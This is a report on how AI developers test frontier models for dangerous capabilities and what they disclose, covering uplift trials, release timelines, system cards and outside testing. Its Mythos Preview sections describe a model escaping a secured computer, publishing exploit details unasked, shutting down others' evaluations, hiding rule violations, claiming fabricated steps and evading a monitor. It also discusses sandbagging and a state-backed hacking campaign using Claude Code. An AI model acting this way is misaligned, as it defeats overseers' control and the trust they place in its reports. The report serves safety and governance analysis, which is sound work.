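So far, relying on test scores seems to have made developers more cautious about novices. Models had beaten experts on biology questions before Active Site's trial, but in the trial they gave novices little measurable help with the full set of tasks. Experts also overestimated how much the models would help. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and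 27% of the AI group would succeed. Virologists were the furthest off, with forecasts of 30% and 40%. A developer that had added safeguards because of high scores or expert opinion would have acted too early, which is usually safer than acting too late.

But one trial of 2025 models is not enough to establish how scores relate to real help, and the relationship may change. If a wrong answer at one step was holding many novices back, a model that gets that step right could help them much more, even if its overall score rises only slightly. People also get better at using AI. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete beginner to gain little from a model at first but perhaps much more after six months of practice. Researchers received a grant in October 2026 to study how well benchmark scores track what models can do in real laboratories, according to the UVA School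 of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026).

Results for novices may also poorly predict how much a model helps other people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic had the opposite impression, that it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that people may not notice mistakes outside their own field.

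It is least clear how much models help skilled groups. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create new kinds of weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A trial with expert teams would be the most direct way to check, but METR expects such trials to be much harder than trials with novices, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

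Another shortcut is to compare a new model with one that people can already use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, without laboratory work, that tested whether an early version of the company's Beam model helped novices more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much risk a release adds. But if every developer compares its model with the latest rival, each release can seem to add little risk while the total help available to an attacker grows a great deal.

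METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model in between. It also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones can take months to develop. The plan depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after release, so it does not work for models whose weights are public.

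## Case histories: what developers knew and when

Forecasts, tests and trials with people all take time, so what a developer can learn before release depends partly on how much time it has. For a few models, developers have published enough dates to compare when they had their first warning, when they tested for dangerous capabilities and when they told the public. ChatGPT agent, one of the four below, is an OpenAI product from 2025 that browses the web and runs programs for its user.

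| | GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | Score forecasts during training, 2022 | Warning about the next model, 24 February 2025 | Warning about OpenAI's models, 25 February 2025 | Strong general ability during training, no date |
| First internal use | No date | No date | No date | 24 February 2026 |
| First dangerous-capability results | Between August 2022 and March 2023 | Before release, no date | Before release, no date | Leap in hacking ability, between 24 February and 7 April 2026 |
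| Public disclosure | 14 March 2023 | 22 May 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 7 April 2026 |
| Known gap before disclosure | 195 to 225 days from the end of training | 87 days from the warning | 142 days from the warning | 42 days from internal use |

The gaps in the last row start from different events, so they are no basis for ranking the companies.

### GPT-4: more than six months of testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. Its forecasts during training covered ordinary programming problems, so it relied on human testers to look for dangerous capabilities. In August 2022 it began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for risks in fields such as cybersecurity and chemistry. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, checked whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help,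 and found them ineffective at both. The center did not test the final version, which could take in longer texts and which OpenAI thought might do somewhat better.

Members of the public were using GPT-4 before they knew which model it was. Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023 but did not confirm that it ran on GPT-4 until the day OpenAI announced the model, 35 days later.

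In March 2023, OpenAI reported in its system card that GPT-4 could explain some security flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building exploits for them. In April 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested a newer version of GPT-4 in a simple agent with a web browser and a terminal. The agent exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when given descriptions of them, and 7% without the descriptions.

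Some of the improvement may have come from OpenAI's updates to the model, and a published description saves an attacker much of the search. Still, OpenAI's testers had GPT-4 for more than half a year and saw little sign of this ability. Extra weeks of testing would not have helped much without agents of this kind, which barely existed in 2022.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent: safeguards without proof

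When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, it said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards. That model, Claude Opus 4, came out 87 days later with the safeguards in place. They included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft.

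Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its newest model, Opus 4, had crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model had. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. The change was partly because of the result of its small trial with written weapons plans. The early warning mattered because good classifiers take months to build, and Anthropic had already published research on them at the start of the year.

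OpenAI gave a similar warning a day after Anthropic's. In the system card for deep research, a tool that writes reports from web sources, it said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. When it released ChatGPT agent on 17 July, it treated the product as having reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence of this.

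Two companies anticipated a threshold several months ahead. Both had been running biology tests for some time, and scores had risen from model to model, which is the easiest situation to forecast from. Neither case shows whether the model had crossed the threshold. Active Site's trial that summer found little measurable help for novices in the laboratory, so the companies may have added safeguards before they were needed. The warnings were also so loosely worded that few people would have counted "a substantial probability" as a failed prediction if the next model had turned out to be harmless.

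### Claude Mythos Preview enters internal use

Early signs from Claude Mythos Preview pointed to general ability rather than any particular danger, but they worried Anthropic enough to change its routine. Previously, staff could start using a new model snapshot once the tests run during training looked satisfactory. This time, only a small group could use the model for the first 24 hours, while specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel.

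The reviewers replayed a week of real coding requests from Anthropic's staff, looked for sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests, and tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The model refused, even under pressure. However, it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had made up, and it was better than its predecessor at carrying out a hidden task without a monitor noticing. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent hidden goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic opened the model to its staff on 24 February 2026.

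The review missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. The model developed a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access, and sent the message. It then posted details of the exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. On another occasion, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it shut down everyone else's similar evaluations. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, it broke a rule and then tried to hide the violation.

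Anthropic says it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them. It says the review fell short because the automated tests could not simulate very long working sessions, a small group could not reproduce the variety of tasks that staff would set, and rare behaviour takes many attempts to see.

A more specific sign had appeared during training. Anthropic used an older model to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts, and researchers read the summaries that looked most concerning. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model being trained had tried to get around restrictions on its network access, usually to download something that would let it skip the assigned work. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. It used the same technique in the later escape. Anthropic says it was not clear at the time how such behaviour would carry over to real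 use, so it had data on the ability before it understood how serious the ability was.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, conclude that testing before deployment is still necessary but cannot be the main way to keep a model under control. They would put more weight on releasing in stages, monitoring the model in use, responding to incidents and regularly renewing permission. Monitored use of Mythos Preview did reveal problems that the tests had not. But during those weeks the model had access to real systems, and some outside pilot users also had early versions, although they reported no serious incidents. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported by mid-2026 that models got past their restrictions during internal testing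 or use and reached outside systems, so a model can do harm before its release.

### Six weeks in which hacking ability came to light

Anthropic has not said exactly when its testers realised how good Mythos Preview was at attacking software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 7 April, describes about a month of testing. In March, the company had written that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. This was true of Opus 4.6, the model its customers had, but readers could not have known that Anthropic's staff were already using a much stronger one.

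The change was largest in building exploits, which is the step that turns a flaw into an attack.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes in 250 attempts |
| Taking full control of open-source programs, with about 7,000 starting points | None | 10 |
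| Reproducing known flaws from a description (the CyberGym benchmark) | 67% | 83% |

A developer that tested only with CyberGym would have seen a solid but unremarkable improvement. Mythos Preview saturated Cybench, solving each of the 35 challenges Anthropic ran on every attempt. Success rates for building exploits, which requires many steps to all work, had stayed close to zero until Mythos Preview.

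Nearly all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, has since fixed. The test also left out the browser's sandbox and other defences. When Anthropic removed the two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it used four flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

Carlini and colleagues also had the model search real software for unknown flaws, partly because it could not have memorised the answers. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. This took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model one evening for a way to take over a computer remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a follow-up published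 on 22 May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say their biggest worry in internal testing was the model's ability to combine such pieces into complete attacks.

Most of this was hard for outsiders to check in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic therefore published hashes of some of its reports and exploits. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but anyone who later sees the document can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had the document in April, but readers can't judge what it contains until they see it.

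Anthropic also hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports. In 89% of cases, they gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls this impressive but incomplete, because Anthropic did not give the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. Other models that catch nearly every real flaw have also reported convincing but nonexistent ones in code that was already fixed.

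The objection is weaker for memory errors, which make up most of Anthropic's examples, than for other kinds of flaw. A standard tool detects memory errors automatically when the program runs, and Anthropic had encountered no false alarms in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. The professionals saw only reports that had passed Anthropic's own filtering, so their 89% figure does not cover everything the model produced.

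The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and also found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models. The model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when AISI told it to and gave it access. In tests by outside partners, an early snapshot could not finish a simulated attack on industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

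### Who learned of it, and in what order

Anthropic told the newsletter Platformer that it had briefed senior US government officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities before the launch (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*).

The public first learned of the model on 26 March, 30 days after staff began using it, when a configuration mistake exposed about 3,000 of Anthropic's internal files, including a draft announcement, according to the blog of the software vendor Miraflow. The magazine Fortune noticed the draft. Anthropic officially announced the model 12 days later, with access only for selected partners. General release followed on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with strong safeguards and kept the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 for approved users, according to the tracking site mythos.one.

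On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, also for a small set of companies. If the source was right, a second developer had comparable abilities and had not yet told the public.

### Which abilities Anthropic trained for

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws. They attribute these abilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomous work, which the company did want. The explanation is plausible, because a programmer who understands how a memory error arises already knows much of what is needed to exploit it. Too little about the training data is public for outsiders to confirm the explanation.

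"Not explicitly" also leaves open the possibility of accidental training. In the episodes where the model got around network restrictions to shortcut its work, doing so could earn it a high score, so a small part of its practice in escaping restrictions may have come from training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that rewarded shortcuts may have contributed to the model's reckless behaviour, but attributes the behaviour mainly to unintended generalisation from other training.

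After staff reported incidents, Anthropic trained against some of this conduct by adding tasks that penalised the model for giving itself extra permissions or using destructive workarounds. The worst incidents all came from versions that predated its most effective changes. These changes altered what the model tended to do but were not meant to remove its skill, so Anthropic still restricted access.

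Anthropic's safety framework set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a misaligned model, and automated research, but not for hacking. Anthropic states in a footnote that the framework did not require it to withhold the model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, finds this alarming and points out that Anthropic knew about the model when it issued the current version of the framework in February. He takes some comfort that the company withheld the model anyway. Still, the most consequential decision in this history rested on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, not on a rule that outsiders could have read in advance.

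### Errors that Anthropic found late

Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that it discovered oversights late in its evaluation. These oversights had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do and of trusting the models' written reasoning too much.

The card reports at least two errors that would have lowered scores. Test software had limited models to 200,000 tokens at a time, even when they could handle a million. Anthropic reran the affected tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and says the new scores did not change its earlier conclusions. The grading on Cybench had marked some correct solutions as wrong. Both corrections changed published results for models that customers were already using.

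Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is sandbagging or planning something it should not. If training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but a technical error let the software that assigns rewards see the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much difference the error made.

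Scores can also depend heavily on the setup. In one test, models had to make a piece of software run as fast as possible. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster, just below the 200 that Anthropic equates with eight hours of expert work. With an experimental scaffold it reached 427, well above the mark for 40 hours and also above the 399 that Mythos Preview reached. On this task, a better scaffold raised the score more than a new generation of model did.

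In the first weeks of internal use, some Anthropic staff also overestimated Mythos Preview, saying it had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had given it. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. Six weeks were enough to reveal an obvious leap in hacking ability, but not to settle a question about the pace of research, where effects take much longer to appear.

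### Abilities found after release

Fang and colleagues found what GPT-4 could do by building better tools for it, but users can also discover a model's capabilities without special tools. On 22 May 2025, 36 days after OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the security researcher Sean Heelan reported that o3 had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Heelan used the ordinary interface for software developers and no agent scaffold.

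Heelan had started with a known flaw, to see whether o3 would find it. o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs and raised a false alarm in 28. At that rate, a tester making six attempts would have missed the ability about 61% of the time. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for cybersecurity, and finding one flaw is consistent with that, because the threshold requires far more. But o3's users now had evidence of a skill useful for attacks that OpenAI's published tests had not shown.

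Reports of misuse are a third source. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group that it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers divided the job into innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was helping with defensive tests.

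Anthropic had expected such abilities to develop, but said it was struck by how quickly attackers were using them at scale. The campaign also exposed weaknesses in Claude, which exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that did not work. The company noticed the activity in mid-September and published its account about two months later. Misuse reports are unusually strong evidence of what a model can do in the real world. But a company can report only the attackers it catches, and it cannot watch people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

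Only some of these discoveries reflect on the quality of testing before release. OpenAI could have run o3 on Linux code a hundred times before launch, but it could not easily have anticipated every tool that others would build for GPT-4 over the following year. Much of what was new in the spying campaign was how the attackers organised it. OpenAI also updated GPT-4 after release, so some of the ability found later may not have existed during the first tests.

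### Missing cases and missing dates

Nobody can work out from these histories how often developers detect dangerous capabilities in time. Companies write long accounts of models that alarmed them or that they believe they handled well. If a developer never noticed a capability, or noticed it and kept quiet, there is no published timeline. The researchers in the sandbagging experiments knew which capabilities were hidden, but nobody has such a list for GPT-4 or Mythos Preview, so nobody can count how many their developers missed.

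The early signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Anthropic saw strong general ability during Mythos Preview's training, and a leap in hacking ability followed. Other training runs may have looked just as promising and produced nothing dangerous. A reader would need to know about those runs too to judge whether such signs are a useful warning.

Most of the story also comes from the developers themselves, who have an interest in how it is told. A company that announces a model too dangerous to release is also advertising how capable the model is. But Anthropic also published a good deal that was embarrassing, disclosing that a review had missed the worst behaviour and that an error had affected three models. It still decides what to leave out. It removed passages from its risk update to protect trade secrets and prevent misuse, although it promised to show them to some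 outside reviewers. It also says it is least able to publish its best evidence that people, not AI, were behind Mythos Preview's unusually fast improvement.

Mowshowitz believes Anthropic's claims about the hacking abilities because the company demonstrated real flaws and won the cooperation of major technology firms, and a false claim would soon have backfired. This is good reason to believe that the abilities exist, but it does not show when Anthropic knew about them. The hashes prove that Anthropic had certain exploits by 7 April, but not whether it found them on 25 February or on 6 April.

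Even the dates that companies give can be less exact than they look. The 24 February date for Mythos Preview, for example, is when the model became available for wide internal use. A small group had already been testing it, and before that it had worked through many training tasks on Anthropic's computers, sometimes getting onto the internet. Investigators with access to the company's logs and messages could establish who knew what on which day, but the public has only the dates that developers chose to publish.

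## What developers publish about their tests

Developers choose how much to reveal about their tests, just as they choose which dates to make public. Most of what outsiders know comes from system cards. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, in which it assesses the danger from all its models together. These documents can run to hundreds of pages, and the system card for Claude Mythos Preview has more than 240. But to check a developer's conclusion, a reader needs to know which abilities the developer tested, on which version of the model, with what elicitation, and what result would have changed its decision.

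### Six developers compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies, using evidence available by 3 June. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The table covers six of the companies, including Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since that date.

| Developer and model | Dangerous capabilities tested | Version tested | Elicitation described | Basis for the decision |
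|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, sabotage, political manipulation | Released version, earlier snapshots, helpful-only version | Longer reasoning, specialist tools, repeated attempts | Mostly expert judgement and comparison with other models |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, deception | Released version, earlier checkpoints, one with fewer refusals | Tools, up to 16 attempts | Partly numerical limits set in advance |
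| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, deception, manipulation | Slightly different from the released version | A longer reasoning mode, with other details in an older report | Early-warning levels below each capability threshold |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, loss of control | Released version, helpful-only version | Tools, up to 30 attempts | Risk levels with unpublished cut-offs |
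| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Biology and chemistry, hacking, deception | Version without safeguards | Little else | No risk level given |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None reported | Released version, according to the company | None | None |

Z.ai did publish GLM-5's score on the hacking benchmark CyberGym, 43.2%, but not as part of a risk assessment.

Google's entry in the institute's survey shows how easily a reader can be misled about which version of a model was tested. Google chose the answer that it had described all changes made after the final tests in the model's documentation. But in its written explanation, it said that the changes were very minor and that it had left them out of the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It pointed instead to its fuller report on the previous model. The changes may well have been harmless, but someone who had only the card could not have known about them.

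OpenAI came closest to stating what would have changed its decision. It set limits in advance for tests of autonomous biological work, and GPT-5.5 scored below them. In cybersecurity, OpenAI would have treated the ability to build complete, working attacks on well-defended real software as evidence that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. GPT-5.5 could not build such attacks by itself.

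Anthropic gave two reasons for concluding that Opus 4.7 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The company had not seen a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The second reason was a judgement by the official in charge of its safety policy, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic also published the model's scores on research tasks but did not use them for this decision, so an outsider who found a mistake in them would not have undermined the conclusion.

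### What a reader needs to judge one score

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is a checklist of 28 items. It covers the threat a test relates to, how the test works, elicitation, the model's results, a baseline such as human performance, and how the developer interprets the results.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They also let the companies respond. Some items are alternatives to each other, which left 23 to compare. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of these, but each did much worse alone. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly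 met 11 of 20 applicable items, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report.

These scores measure reporting, so a developer could run an excellent test and still score badly. McCaslin also led the work on STREAM, and the companies wrote these reports before it existed. But Reed and colleagues picked three of the most detailed reports of the time, so the industry as a whole would probably have scored worse.

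The o3 report shows why such details matter. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, while human experts average about 22%. The easier format may have hidden o3's improvement at solving virology laboratory problems because both models had already reached the highest score it could usefully measure.

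| What a reader needs | What OpenAI published about this test |
|---|---|
| Format of the questions | Yes, but not how the format might affect the result |
| Score of human experts | Yes |
| Margin of error | No |
| Sample question and answer | No |
| Full account of elicitation | No |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | No |

SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues also note that OpenAI very clearly explained a similar change in another biology test.

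All three reports left out the last three items in the table for every test. The Gemini report also left out human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version of the test.

The number of questions also affects how precise a score is. If a model gets 60% of 350 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points. With 33 questions, the size of a private bioweapons test in the Opus 4 report, it is about 17 points. Anthropic reported the number of questions but described them too generally for readers to tell whether they tested memory or the ability to plan.

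Some reporting has improved. For one laboratory test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that it asked three questions about each of 52 protocols. It also reported that 12 experts with doctorates provided the human baseline, and that their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.

### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts in AI and its governance to grade the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts chose how to weight the indicators within each area, and the institute averaged their grades. In risk assessment, the area that covers dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. Meta got a D+, xAI got a D−, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

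The overall grades, which ranged from Anthropic's C+ to three Fs, are less useful here because they also reflect military work, lobbying, and whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. Mistral, which came last, objected to the method, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Even the risk assessment grade partly depends on how much a company discloses. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also struggles to tell poor practice from poor disclosure, so a company that tests carefully in secret could get the same F as one that doesn't test at all. This is a particular problem with Chinese companies, which must carry out some security assessments for regulators, although no binding national rule in China specifically covers the most severe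 risks.

The institute also surveyed the companies, and five of the nine replied. In one question, it asked whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. OpenAI said they came after, and one other company said they came before. In the previous survey, which the Future of Life Institute ran in winter 2025, OpenAI gave the same answer, one company said its outside tests came before, and another said that some did.

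Outside tests cannot influence the decision to begin broad internal use if they happen after it has started. That matters most for risks inside the company, such as sabotage and automated AI research. OpenAI told the institute that strong hacking ability can make internal use riskier, because it could help a model steal its own weights or sabotage research. OpenAI also described a system that monitors its internal coding agents and reads their full reasoning. This monitoring could catch problems early, but it does not replace an outside check before staff start using the model.

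The order of these steps became more important in September, when OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI had said in the winter survey that it had no such model. According to METR, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches this threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it.

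### Missing, late and revised reports

The Future of Life Institute found no results from dangerous-capability tests in the documents for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. A reader cannot tell whether the companies ran no such tests or ran them without publishing the results.

Other reports come out after the public can already use the model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card in April, but it did not publish the fuller report that Reed and colleagues studied until 27 June.

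Developers also revise cards after release. OpenAI (2026) updated some of GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests on 22 September, almost three weeks after launch, and added the new results. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Among other corrections to the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model. Both companies list such changes, so readers can see when the evidence has changed. Because of these updates, however, a card may describe tests that the developer ran after deciding to release the model.

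System cards normally accompany a release, so they leave out models that a company keeps for itself. AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that companies have a growing incentive to keep models internal, since a model that speeds up research is valuable partly because rivals don't have it. Risk reports can cover some of these models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on unreleased models and discusses Claude Mythos 5 and a system identified only as "Model 2".

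Leading developers may be disclosing less than they used to. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, concludes that they are, and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

### From thresholds to overall judgement

Anthropic's older safety policy, in the version METR examined in December 2025, paired each capability threshold with a set of safeguards. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to apply the stricter safeguards paired with it.

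In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy based on an overall judgement of risk. It now publishes regular risk reports, and when it releases a significantly more capable model, it must explain how that model changes the latest report's analysis. Mythos Preview was the first model to get a system card under the new policy. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new kinds to be low, with substantial uncertainty. It judged the risk from misaligned models (those that might act against their developer's wishes) to be very low but higher than before. In September, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models to low.

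There are good reasons for the change. Developers learn little from saturated tests, and an honest estimate with its uncertainty may inform readers better. The old policy also relied on judgement, as when Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

But overall judgements are harder for outsiders to challenge. The new policy still has a threshold for automated research. Mythos Preview would have crossed it if AI were compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic could not publish its best evidence that AI was not behind the model's fast improvement, so readers could not check the most important step in its argument.

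Developers can also change their thresholds. In its August report, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, six months after adopting the policy. A developer can therefore reach the same conclusion about a threshold in two reports even though the threshold changed between them.

The February policy also weakened Anthropic's promise to pause development on its own if it could not keep the risk acceptable. The company's response would now depend partly on its competitors. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar commitments. The institute's reviewers still rated Anthropic's framework the most detailed, partly because it provides for outside reviews of risk reports,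 which METR has since carried out.

The institute wants companies to replace vague thresholds with numerical ones, but these help only if companies act on them. xAI's framework relies more on numerical benchmarks than most. Yet xAI gave Grok 4.1 no risk level, and the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

### Why developers withhold details

Developers have a strong case for withholding details that could help an attacker, such as a full set of bioweapons questions with expert answers. But this does not justify leaving out the number of questions, the margin of error or the experts' average score. Developers can publish a sample question with parts blacked out, as OpenAI has done. When a developer leaves out a sensitive detail, STREAM still gives credit if a third party confirms that detail.

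Another reason to keep test questions private is contamination. If they appear online, they may end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well from memory. This is a good reason to withhold most of a test, but Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single question would show readers what the test involves while preserving most of the benefit of secrecy.

Trade secrets cover more of what a developer could publish about its tests. A scaffold that brings out a model's best performance may also be part of a product, and a full account of how AI speeds up a company's research would show rivals how that research works. Much of the best evidence about automated AI research is therefore commercially sensitive, and outsiders cannot replace it by testing the released model themselves. But a company can name the version it tested without revealing how it built the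 model.

Developers rarely say what result would have changed their decision, and none of these reasons explains why. Microsoft's safety framework, which METR quotes, gives a different reason for preferring qualitative thresholds, which is that they offer "important flexibility" while the science is young. A developer that commits to a number too early may find that the test was flawed, or that models reach the number without becoming dangerous.

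This is a fair reason to let developers change their minds, but they could still write down in advance what they expect to conclude from different results. If publishing this rule would help attackers or rivals, a developer could publish a hash of it before testing, as Anthropic did with its software exploits, and reveal the rule later. Readers could then see whether the developer had followed its rule or changed it after seeing the scores.

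## Outside testers who receive a model before release

Outside testers can run the model and produce their own test scores, whereas readers of a system card have to trust the developer's.

In the usual arrangement, the developer gives the tester access to a near-final version of the model a few days or weeks before release. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the tester sends it prompts through an interface, much as a paying customer would, without the access an employee has. The tester signs a confidentiality agreement and reports to the developer first. Some findings may later appear in the system card or the tester's own report.

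The testers include METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies whether models deceive people. They also include two government bodies, AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States. CAISI seems to have been renamed, since AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) calls its American partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

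The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe. It thought such tests could still check companies' claims, push companies to do better and give governments warning of what was coming. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, similarly says that an outsider can confirm a developer's work by rerunning its tests or examining its reasoning, or can try different methods to see whether they lead to the same conclusion. Developers also hire outsiders for expertise they lack, but this mostly improves the developer's own testing and gives the public no independent check.

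### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much testers can learn depends on what the developer lets them do with the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access.

With black-box access, testers can send prompts and read the outputs but cannot see inside the model. Their access can still be much better than the public's, because the developer may supply a helpful-only version, turn off the filters that block dangerous requests, or let testers read the model's reasoning. The reasoning can help them tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it held back.

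Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next token, and can let testers fine-tune the model on their own data. If a model has a 0.1% chance of answering a question with a particular word, a black-box tester who asks the question 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing that word, while a grey-box tester can read the 0.1% after asking once. The advantage is smaller for long answers, because a model can express the same dangerous advice in many ways.

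With white-box access, testers can read and change all of a model's internal activity and train the model towards any goal they choose. They can do this through a special interface or in the developer's offices, so that the weights never leave the developer's control.

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels based on these depths and on how much information testers receive. They intend the levels to give a concrete meaning to the "appropriate" access that a European code of practice asks developers to provide.

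| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information provided | When it might be suitable |
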